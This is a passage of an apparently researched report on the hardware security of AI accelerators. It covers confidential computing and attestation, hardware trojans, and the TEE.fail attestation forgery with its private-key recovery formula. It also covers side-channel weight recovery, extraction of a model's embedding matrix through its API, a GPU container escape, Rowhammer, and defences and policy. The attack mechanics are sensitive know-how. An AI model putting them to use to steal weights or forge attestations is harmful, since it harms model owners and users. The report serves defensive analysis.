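Most checks for backdoors would miss this because the altered network exists only inside the chip. The owner could compare the model file with the original bit by bit, or search the weights for signs of tampering, and find nothing wrong. Running the same inputs on a different kind of chip would reveal a difference only if one of the inputs contained the trigger.

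The attack is less plausible against a large language model in the cloud. The attacker has to specify which weights the trojan replaces and with what values, and those choices suit only one version of one model. Developers replace their models much faster than anyone can design a chip. Warnecke and colleagues made their trojan configurable, so that an attacker can supply the values later, but the attacker then has to reach the chip again inside a guarded data centre. A trojan that leaked data or caused failures on a signal would not depend on a particular model, but the attacker would still need access to the chip.

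There seems to be no public report of a trojan in an accelerator that serves cloud customers. This is less reassuring than a lack of Rowhammer reports would be, because Rowhammer causes crashes and raises error counts. A trojan that waits for a rare trigger may leave nothing for an operator to find, and few operators have the equipment to compare a finished chip with its design.

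## Confidential computing and attestation on accelerators

Confidential computing is the main protection that chip makers offer for weights and prompts in use, so the fourth premise depends partly on how well it works. It keeps the operator's software out of the area where the model runs and gives the customer a signed report, called an attestation, identifying the chip, firmware and software in use there. NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper GPUs in 2023 and, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, also supports it on Blackwell and Rubin.

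### From a protected machine to a released key

For confidential computing, a GPU needs a CPU with matching protection, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). Suppose a company wants to run a private model on an H100 in a cloud whose operator it doesn't trust. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out most of the following steps from NVIDIA's drivers and patents, and each step adds something the company has to trust.

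1. The CPU creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory. The operator's hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can stop the machine but can't read it. The company must trust the CPU maker and all the software inside the virtual machine, including NVIDIA's driver.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it closes most of its control registers and nearly all its memory to the host. The company must trust this firmware, most of which NVIDIA keeps secret, and the factory that burned an identity key into the chip.
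3. The driver and the GPU set up an encrypted link. They agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's memory, so the driver puts encrypted data in a shared area, the bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The company must trust the driver to encrypt everything sensitive.
4. The GPU signs a report containing hashes, which are short fingerprints, of its firmware and settings. The CPU signs a similar report about the virtual machine. The company must trust that nobody else has the signing keys.
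5. The company checks both reports. For the GPU, a program called a verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's approved values. A match shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, not that the firmware has no flaws. The GPU's verifier runs inside the virtual machine, so its verdict is worth little unless the company has also checked the CPU's report from outside.
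6. A key service releases the key that decrypts the model. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes technology news, describes a design in which this happens only after the checks succeed. The virtual machine then decrypts the model and sends it to the GPU over the encrypted link. A prompt can travel in a similar way if the user's device encrypts it with a key that only the virtual machine can use. The company must trust whoever runs the key service and sets its rules.

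Confidential computing protects the party that checks the attestation report. A developer that rents GPUs can use it to keep its model weights from the cloud operator, but the developer's software inside the virtual machine still reads every prompt. A chat user gets comparable protection only if the user's device checks a report and someone independent has examined what the approved software does with the user's text.

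### What stays readable

The main differences between the two generations concern the GPU's memory and the links between GPUs:

| Data | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's memory on the host | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, apart from some control data | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Readable | Encrypted |
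| Weights and KV cache in HBM | Readable, but closed to the host | Disputed |
| Numbers in the arithmetic units | Readable | Readable |

On the H100, the weights are stored unencrypted in HBM. A firewall on the chip stops the host from reading them, but it would not stop someone who could attach a probe to the memory. NVIDIA excludes this attack from its threat model. Gu, Valdez and colleagues consider the exclusion reasonable because opening the package to reach the memory is likely to destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues also cite speed, since the GPU reads the weights for every token and would have to decrypt them each time.

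Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that it does, but they could not test this because no cloud offered them a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues write that neither Hopper nor Blackwell encrypts HBM. NVIDIA says the B200 and B300 support encrypted NVLink connections among up to eight GPUs, but this protects data moving between GPUs, not data stored in HBM. Owners of valuable weights would be wise to assume that the weights can be read from memory inside the GPU package.

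The first confidential software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, too few for a large model. A later mode, Protected PCIe, puts eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one virtual machine, but NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to make it faster. Someone who could tap those links would therefore see readable data. Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

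NVIDIA says Vera Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*). Traffic between racks is still outside that area, according to Jain and colleagues, so a service that spreads one model over several racks has to encrypt that traffic by other means.

### What an independent test found on the H100

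NVIDIA publishes few details of how its confidential computing works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues added monitoring code to the open parts of its software. They also wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and tried to read 4.2 million register positions on an H100. Normally, 7.94% of these positions returned a value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. The team couldn't tell what most of the registers that were still readable do, because NVIDIA has not documented them.

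Other leaks came from the bounce buffers. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not their headers, so a hostile host can see when commands are waiting and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. Large memory transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing freed memory is unprotected, so a host might fake it.

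None of these findings exposed weights or prompts. However, NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which move most of this data, are closed source, and the team rated their protection as unknown. The team could see that the libraries fetched encryption keys, but not everything the libraries did with them. Customers therefore still largely have to trust NVIDIA to protect their weights and prompts.

### How much speed it costs

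NVIDIA reports that inference in confidential mode ran at up to 98% of normal speed in its tests, a loss of 2% at best. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4% to 8% on the H100, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports an overhead below 7% for most typical requests and almost none for larger models. Jain and colleagues cite 10% to 20% more latency, but they are promoting an alternative, and their figure covers protected CPUs as well as GPUs.

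The overhead is small because little data crosses the encrypted link once the model is loaded. A 1,000-token prompt is only about 2 kilobytes. The overhead rises when a service keeps moving data between the host and the GPU, for example by shifting KV caches to host memory. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues in which swapping models took longer in confidential mode.

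Newer hardware should reduce this overhead by encrypting the link directly, eliminating bounce buffers. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this method, and software support has lagged. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux first gained support for direct link encryption only in February 2026.

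In the earlier example of a fully busy fleet of 10,000 accelerators, a 2% loss means buying about 200 more chips, and an 8% loss about 870. Large operators could afford this, but many have yet to adopt confidential computing. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, reported by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations used it in production and 57% were testing it. These figures include uses unrelated to AI. Jain and colleagues believe that most inference runs without confidential computing.

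### How TEE.fail forged the reports

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix showed that they could steal such a key from a fully updated Intel server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the attack. The researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a DDR5 memory module and its slot and recorded the traffic. They built their equipment for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron, although an earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

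The traffic was encrypted, but in a way that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted pattern. An attacker who knows which values a program might store can therefore list their encrypted patterns and recognise them later, without the encryption key. The attack on the signing key went as follows:

1. The team changed the operating system so that the data they wanted was on the one memory module they could watch. Intel requires at least eight modules for this protection, and the interposer covered only one of a module's two channels.
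2. They had the server sign a report. To do this, the processor picks a secret number k and works through it a few bits at a time, looking up a value in a table for each group of bits.
3. The team matched the encrypted patterns on the memory connection with their list of table entries. Each match revealed a few bits of k, until they had the whole number.
4. From k and the finished signature, they calculated the private key.

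The last step is simple arithmetic. A signature of this type consists of two public numbers, r and s, which depend on the private key d, the hash h of the signed message and a public constant n:

s = (h + r · d) / k (mod n)

Anyone who learns k can solve this for d:

d = (s · k − h) / r (mod n)

The team needed only one signature to steal the key, which let them sign reports identifying any machine as a genuine protected Intel machine. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD server.

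The attack on NVIDIA was less direct. The team took a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, without stealing a key from the GPU or reading its memory. They paired it with the forged Intel report, which certified a virtual machine that had no protection. They then ran a language model chat program without any protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's check. Press coverage such as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* obscures this difference by describing the attack as defeating the protections of all three makers. Still, a key service that accepted the two reports would have released the key to the model's weights to an unprotected machine.

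The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, which rules out an ordinary tenant but not an operator or anyone who buys a server. Because the attacker can use one stolen key to attest other machines, they can carry out the physical attack at home. The risk is greatest in networks that accept strangers' computers as long as they pass attestation, and several of the team's targets were such networks. A customer of a large cloud would have to worry about a dishonest operator or a well-placed insider.

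### How the makers replied

The TEE.fail team told Intel about the attack in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that, for the same reason, it plans no fix.

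Makers sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD lists fixes from December 2025 for another attack that needs physical access, as an additional layer of defence. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness lies in how the processor encrypts memory. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, can't change the encryption method. Intel's earlier protection for desktop chips didn't have this weakness but could cover only 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte.

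Chuang and colleagues expect users to rely on proof of location instead, accepting reports only from processors known to be in a guarded data centre. This stops an attacker with a server at home, but the customer must trust the operator to guard the machine. Confidential computing on current servers can therefore protect a customer from an operator's software and most of its staff, but not from an operator willing to tamper with its own hardware.

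### Why encryption does not hide timing or power use

The arithmetic units work on unencrypted values even when data is encrypted on its way to the chip, so a multiplication takes the same time and draws about the same current. A probe therefore picks up the same signal as it would without encryption. Encrypting a transfer also leaves its size and timing visible unless the sender pads it. For example, a host that passes on an encrypted answer one token at a time can still count the tokens.

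In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) used memory-access patterns to recover weights from a small network with 11 inputs. The network ran in Intel's SGX, which protects a single program on a CPU. The attacker controls the operating system, knows the network's architecture and can choose its inputs, but can't read the protected memory. By interrupting the program after every instruction, the attacker can see which pages of memory it uses.

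Many activation functions calculate an exponential, eᶻ, and common software uses different methods for different values of z, switching at about z = 0.35 and again at about 88.72. The attacker can tell from the page accesses which method the program used, and so can find z by adjusting an input until the method changes.

In the first layer, with all other inputs set to zero, z = w · x + b, where w is the secret weight and b a secret constant called the bias. Suppose the route changes at x = −0.325 and at x = 43.86. Then:

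w = (88.72 − 0.35) / (43.86 + 0.325) = 2

b = 88.72 − 2 × 43.86 = 1

The attacker can find each change by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. After 20 steps, the range is about a million times smaller. After an initial calibration, Spielman and colleagues needed about 20 queries per weight to get within 1% on average. They recovered all the weights and biases of the first layer, but only some of those in deeper layers.

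The result shows that a protected area can leak weights without physical access, but the method would be very hard to apply to a large language model. At 20 queries per weight, 70 billion weights would take 1.4 trillion queries, even if the method worked on every layer. The attack also relies on interrupting a CPU program at every instruction, which a hostile host can't do in the same way to a program on a GPU. Developers can prevent the leak by writing functions that follow the same execution path for every input, as is already done in cryptographic software.

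Encrypted memory can leak weights in another way. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists *HyperTheft*, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted data. Like TEE.fail, this kind of attack exploits encryption that produces recognisable patterns.

Confidential computing weakens the fourth premise mainly for attackers who control the host's software or tap the connection between the CPU and the GPU. It does little against contention on hardware outside the protected area, such as a shared memory controller. Blocking the host's access to GPU memory also doesn't prevent bit flips, so protection against Rowhammer still depends on the memory chips and their ECC.

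### TPUs, Trainium and private AI services

Google and Amazon sign the firmware for their own chips, and they are also the cloud operators that a customer may want to keep out. Attestation can show which approved software is running, but it can't stop either company from approving different software.

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for phone features that need more computing power than a phone has. The service runs on TPUs in a protected environment, and the phone checks an attestation before it sends any data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk to users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. The service covers Google's own models and does not give customers who rent TPUs a signed report about the chip.

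Amazon isolates its customers' machines with Nitro, a set of separate cards and a small hypervisor, and says its staff cannot log in to the hosts. In 2024 it announced plans for an encrypted path to Trainium2 chips, in which its key service would release a decryption key only to software that passes the customer's checks. This resembles the last step of NVIDIA's scheme, but Amazon would supply the chip, the isolation and the key service. Customers who use NVIDIA GPUs in Amazon's cloud can at least rely on a second company for the GPU's attestation report.

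Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's own chips, gives outsiders more to examine. Apple publishes the software image of every production release in a public log, and a user's device refuses to send a request to a server that can't prove it is running one of them. Apple would have to defeat this check to secretly send one user's requests to different software. Researchers can run the images on a Mac and search them for flaws. Outsiders still can't inspect the chips in the servers, so they have to trust that Apple built the hardware as it describes.

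In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference, which they presented as research. It is meant to protect both the developer's weights and users' prompts, and it can work with accelerators that have no confidential mode. A small trusted program decrypts the data and accepts only approved inference code. Without a confidential mode, the accelerator and its connection to the host may still handle readable data, so the design depends more on keeping other software and people away from the machine. Outsiders can judge the published design, but to know whether a particular request was protected, they would need a report that their own devices can check.

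### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, the defence that Jain and colleagues propose, is for developers who can't use confidential computing or who worry about readable HBM. It doesn't encrypt anything. It makes a stolen copy of accelerator memory harder to put back together, in three ways:

- It loads the model's layers in random order.
- It scatters the model's memory pages, each of 2 megabytes, across the GPU's physical memory, and can move them again later. The GPU's page tables keep track of them, so the model runs as usual.
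- It fills the connection between the host and the GPU with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone copying the memory over the same connection.

The CloakLM team tested it by attacking their own models. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt 16 layers of a Llama model, about 11 gigabytes, from a raw memory copy in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. That much data fills 32 memory pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

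That number may make the defence look stronger than it is. The simulated attacker tried different arrangements of the pages until the model gave a known correct answer. A cleverer attacker might compare the contents of the pages to find pairs that fit together, and 32 pages form only 992 ordered pairs. The test does not show whether real weights have enough of a pattern for this to work.

These measures add little delay. The dummy traffic adds about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte when the model loads, or 77 seconds for 70 gigabytes, and scattering the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in the model's answers afterwards if pages moved at most about once every 1,000 model steps. They tested models of 8 to 30 billion weights on L40S cards, which have GDDR6 memory, although the paper calls it HBM.

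The dummy traffic mainly slows theft. Copying 48 gigabytes took over 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds, and at that rate 70 gigabytes would take about 12 minutes. Jain and colleagues also exclude attackers who control the host or can read the GPU's page tables, because the tables reveal where every page is. The Rowhammer attacks on workstation GPUs give an attacker this access, so CloakLM would not protect a model from them.

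## How hardware compares with other ways in, and what follows for deployed systems

The fifth premise is that hardware is a better route for some attackers than the alternatives. An attack can be profitable (pV − C above zero) and still be a poor choice if another attack has a higher expected gain. In the earlier example, a $2 million hardware attack on weights worth $100 million had a 5% chance of success, for an expected gain of $3 million. Suppose the same thief could spend $200,000 on deceptive emails to employees, with a 4% chance of getting the weights. The expected gain would be $3.8 million, so the thief would start with the emails. If the company then issued hardware security keys and the chance fell to 1%, the expected gain from the emails would drop to $0.8 million, and the hardware attack would become the better choice.

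The premise therefore depends partly on how well the target has secured the many other ways in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, drawn from interviews with more than 30 experts and from past break-ins. Only two of them, side channels and breaking a device's physical protection, are plainly hardware attacks by the definition used here. A few others, such as tampering with machine-learning equipment before delivery, can involve hardware. The rest mostly concern software flaws, logins, careless configuration, people and buildings.

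| Route | Position needed | Main cost | What the owner might notice | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying through the API | API user | Query fees and training | Unusual queries | An imitation of the model |
| Stolen login | None at first | Deceiving an employee | Odd logins, large transfers | Possibly all the weights |
| Insider | Employee or technician | A bribe, risk of prison | Access records | Possibly all the weights |
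| Container escape | Program in a container on the host | Little, once the flaw is public | Strange programs on the host | Control of the host |
| GPU Rowhammer | CUDA program on the same card | Card rental, rare skills | Memory errors, if ECC is on | Everything in the card's memory |
| Physical side channel | Beside the chip | An identical chip, weeks of work | An opened machine | Mostly the architecture |
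| Contention channel | Co-tenant | Rental | Very little | Model identity, answer lengths |

### Copying a model through its API

Model extraction, which trains a substitute on the target model's answers, requires only an account. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $40,000 at $40 per million tokens, the lowest output price for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. The attacker must also pay to train the substitute, but gets a working model without physical access to a data centre.

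Attackers can spend less by using earlier answers to choose more informative questions. Zhao and colleagues cite work that reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources. Providers can watch for suspicious query patterns, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Providers can also alter the outputs slightly, though this makes the service worse for honest customers too.

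The substitute imitates the original model but doesn't contain its weights, and it may do well on the tasks its training covered and badly on others. Some attacks, however, recover parts of a model exactly. RAND notes that researchers extracted the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. These matrices relate a model's internal numbers to the tokens in its vocabulary.

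The attack works because a language model ends with a simple multiplication:

z = W · x

Here x is a list of h internal numbers, and z contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 130,000 tokens and h is 8,000, each z has 130,000 numbers but can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. An attacker who collects slightly more than 8,000 values of z finds that the additional ones are linear combinations of the earlier ones. This reveals h, and the collected values also determine W up to a change of coordinates.

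W would have about a billion weights, or 1.5% of a 70-billion-weight model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues reported that recovering this layer from two older OpenAI models cost less than $20. A provider can make the attack much harder by returning text without token scores. RAND's experts disagreed about how hard it would be to extract a whole model with such methods, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

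Physical side channels have so far worked best for recovering architectures, but attackers can get these more easily through the API or from the people who built the model. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. Extending RAND's work in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how attackers might obtain the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. The experts rated getting them through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states.

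### Stolen logins and insiders

An attacker with a stolen login or help from a dishonest employee can get all of a model's weights at once. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral. Both apparently leaked through outsiders to whom the company had given access, and neither leak required an attack on a chip.

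An attacker can also look for a badly guarded copy of the model. Researchers make temporary copies, training leaves intermediate versions behind, and backups may sit on systems that nobody monitors. RAND gives the example of Uber, where attackers found backups of user databases outside the main production systems.

The main deterrent for an insider is the risk of getting caught. Good access records raise that risk, as does limiting the number of people who can reach the weights. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant danger but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

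### A container escape and Rowhammer compared

In July 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that lets containers use a GPU. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with high privileges. The helper accepted settings from the container, including one that tells Linux which library to load first. With a three-line Dockerfile, an attacker could build a container that held a malicious library and named it in that setting, and the helper would run the library with full control of the host.

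GPUBreach gives an attacker the same kind of control by flipping bits in GPU memory. Lin and colleagues first had to work out where NVIDIA's driver places its page tables and move those tables next to weak memory cells. The container flaw did not depend on the type of memory, so it also affected servers with the large HBM chips that nobody has publicly attacked with Rowhammer.

An attacker able to use either Rowhammer or the container flaw would have chosen the container flaw. But NVIDIA fixed that flaw with an update, which protects any operator that installs it, whereas weak memory cells stay in a card for as long as it is in use. Rowhammer is therefore most useful against an operator that keeps its software up to date but rents out vulnerable cards. Such operators are probably less common than those that are late with updates.

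Giving each customer a separate virtual machine limits both attacks, because the attacker then needs another flaw to reach anyone else.

### The best route to each asset

An attacker who wants a frontier model's weights would do better to use a login or an insider, since no published hardware attack has recovered such weights. The exception is a smaller private model on a shared workstation card, where a stranger may be able to copy the model with Rowhammer.

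An attacker who wants a particular customer's prompts can more easily steal the customer's password or find stored conversations than pick that customer's data out of a batch on a chip. Hardware becomes a more attractive target if the service deletes conversations immediately and uses confidential computing, because the attacker then has few other places to look.

The case for attacking hardware is strongest when the goal is sabotage. Editing the stored model leaves a changed file that the owner could find, while changing the weights or code in GPU memory leaves the file intact, as GPUBreach and the *Evil from Within* trojan showed in different ways. An attacker who wants only a few wrong answers can often get them more easily with misleading inputs.

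Attackers who want to steal computing time have little reason to use hardware attacks. RAND describes flaws in Ray, a program for managing AI workloads, that let attackers take over machines and mine cryptocurrency. Software attacks are also usually an easier way to gain control of a host, and RAND found in 2024 that people were still reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers at a high rate.

### The sceptics' case

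There still seems to be no public report of criminals or spies using a hardware attack on an AI accelerator. RAND looked for real cases of every attack route on its list. It found some for side channels in general, but its examples for accelerators come from laboratories. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) include Rowhammer among eleven major attacks on AI, and note that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that draws on real incidents, had no entry for Rowhammer.

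Sceptics can add that the strongest laboratory results come from edge devices, workstation cards and FPGAs, while the most valuable models run on other chips. The techniques also require people who understand both memory chips and GPU drivers. Such people are rare, and a criminal group might achieve more with phishing emails.

The lack of reports is weaker evidence if many attacks remain secret. Suppose each successful attack has a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 35% if there had been 10 attacks and 0.5% if there had been 50. The lack of reports is good evidence against widespread use, but it is compatible with a handful of attacks by careful states.

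### Why a state might choose differently

Governments have used physical side channels for decades. RAND describes how the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. The equipment has become cheaper. In one later experiment, researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. Many of RAND's experts thought a side channel could not carry a whole model but could reveal a key that unlocks it.

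A state also calculates C differently. If it spends $20 million developing a technique and $200,000 on each use, the first theft costs $20.2 million and each later one only $200,000. RAND warns that estimates based on the full price of an attack don't account for this, because states build such tools in advance and reuse them.

This doesn't show that a state would prefer hardware attacks, because states can also reuse the software flaws they collect and the insiders they recruit. Hardware attacks make sense for them mainly where those other routes are blocked, such as at a data centre cut off from the internet or in a service whose staff cannot read the data.

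Only some hardware attacks leave few traces. A program that times its own memory reads looks harmless, and an antenna near a machine leaves nothing in the logs, but Rowhammer is much easier to detect if ECC is on. RAND's national-security experts said that the great majority of sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, but they were referring to state attacks in general, not hardware attacks specifically.

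AI may change these costs. GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox show that finding exploits no longer always requires an expensive specialist. The UK's AI Security Institute also measured only a short lag between closed and open models, so new abilities like this soon reach people whom no provider can monitor.

So far, AI models have probably helped software attacks more than hardware ones. A model can read source code and test its guesses thousands of times an hour, but it can't remove a heat sink and place a probe. Rowhammer is an exception. A program can try a new pattern on a rented card and immediately check for flipped bits, so AI could take over much of the search for patterns that work. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix software flaws, and flaws in silicon would then make up a larger share of those that remain. There is little evidence yet on how quickly either change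 is happening.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND groups defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of hardware and physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices that block malicious start-up code |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres |
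| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Separate devices for weights, searches for hidden equipment |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, basic protection against emissions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Noise and delays against side channels, formally verified hardware |

RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it prevents. Measures against emissions first appear at SL4, so RAND treated attacks that use emissions as mainly a threat from states, which still looks reasonable. Defenses against Rowhammer on GPUs may belong at a lower level, since a university group got the attack working on cards that anyone can rent.

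A limit on output can slow the theft of a model. Suppose a machine serves 1,000 users at once and sends each of them 50 tokens per second, at 17 bits per token. Its answers total 850,000 bits per second. If hardware capped output at that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection would need almost 8 days to copy a 70-gigabyte model, or 109 days to copy a 1-terabyte model. A thief who used only 1% of the connection, to avoid interrupting the service, would need about 2 years for the smaller model and 30 years for the larger one. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

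In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. It made small corrections to the report that June and seems not to have replaced the levels since. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the original levels for weights and add a parallel set for design knowledge. Others are trying to turn the levels into technical standards. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on requirements for SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes plans for a draft standard, with one working group on machines and another on the supply chain.

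RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data centre in which special circuits let data move in only one direction between parts of the system. RAND says operators could build it with proven technology, but the design's fixed software and limited connections suit national security work better than a public chatbot.

### What laws and commitments say about hardware

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". The security chapter of the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice is more specific. It calls for encrypted weights, keys held in a dedicated security chip, and restricted access to data centres, and it recommends confidential computing where this is available and appropriate. Signatories have to plan for insiders and for outside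 attackers who don't work for a state. This is close to the aim of RAND's SL3, although RAND doesn't introduce confidential computing until SL4.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but lets them choose the hardware protections.

At the federal level, NIST has published non-binding draft guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares AI data centres with older supercomputers. NIST invited comments until 25 September 2026. The threats discussed in the draft include vulnerable accelerators, tampered firmware and customers who share machines, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

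Technical standards have begun to cover accelerators too. The European standards body ETSI released a specification for AI computing platforms in June 2026, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026). It includes isolation of accelerator resources and decryption tied to particular hardware, as Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified facilities, current standards rarely recommend enough protection against emissions.

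The laboratories' policies mostly set security goals and give less detail about chips. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels and recommends up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND's list for SL4 includes "Confidential computing (when available)" and "Hardware-enforced limits on output rate". When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described limits on the data that can leave the systems holding the weights. These limits would slow any thief who sends the weights out over the network, including one who got in through a bit-flip attack rather than a password.

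Laboratories can change such policies, and competition gives them a reason to. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare four ways to govern security. They expect self-regulation to achieve the least security and legally enforced standards the most, at the highest cost to industry. They think only enforced standards are likely to require all high-risk developers to defend against attacks by states.

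### What four kinds of user can do

An ordinary API user can't inspect or configure the provider's chips. The main dangers are stolen account details, exposure of stored conversations, and timing attacks on a shared prompt cache. With little effort, users can protect their accounts with a second login step and remove passwords and names from prompts. Companies can also ask whether the provider keeps a separate cache for each customer and how long it stores conversations. For medical or legal work, a service that lets the user's own device check an attestation may be worth a higher price or a less capable model.

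A company that hosts its own model has more to protect, unless the model is an unmodified open one. It should first close the easiest routes by deleting spare copies of the weights, limiting who can read them, and updating drivers and container software promptly. It should also limit queries per account and avoid returning token scores. Renting whole machines prevents most attacks by co-tenants, although a malicious library on the company's own machine could still use Rowhammer. On a vulnerable card, turning on ECC and the IOMMU is worth the slowdown. Confidential computing usually reduces speed only slightly and makes sense if the company doesn't trust the cloud operator's software or staff. Shielding against emissions is probably not worth the cost except for a laboratory that expects states to attack it.

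Most co-tenant attacks affect tenants who rent part of a shared GPU. They include Rowhammer on some GDDR6 cards, reading leftover data on AMD chips without the fix, and timing a neighbour's activity. The tenant should first ask for a separate virtual machine and an updated container toolkit. NVIDIA's management tool, nvidia-smi, shows whether ECC is on. If ECC is off on a vulnerable card and the provider won't turn it on, the tenant should choose a different card or provider. MIG protects better than time-slicing, but it doesn't hide everything. Renting a whole GPU is the simplest protection for a valuable model or valuable data, but it may cost about eight times as much as renting an eighth of one, which is hard to justify for a small public model.

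Owners of edge devices have the most reason to worry about physical attacks, since researchers have demonstrated them on such devices and a thief can take one away. Copying an unprotected model file is easier than measuring a chip, so the manufacturer should encrypt the file and give each device its own key. The manufacturer should also assume that a determined attacker can learn the model's architecture. The randomised defence for Edge TPUs slows inference too much for most products. A company with a very valuable model can keep it on a server and put only a smaller one on the device. For a camera in a private place, a lock on the case and a way to detect tampering are likely to be better value than shielding the chip, because someone who can hold a probe to the chip can usually record the picture directly.
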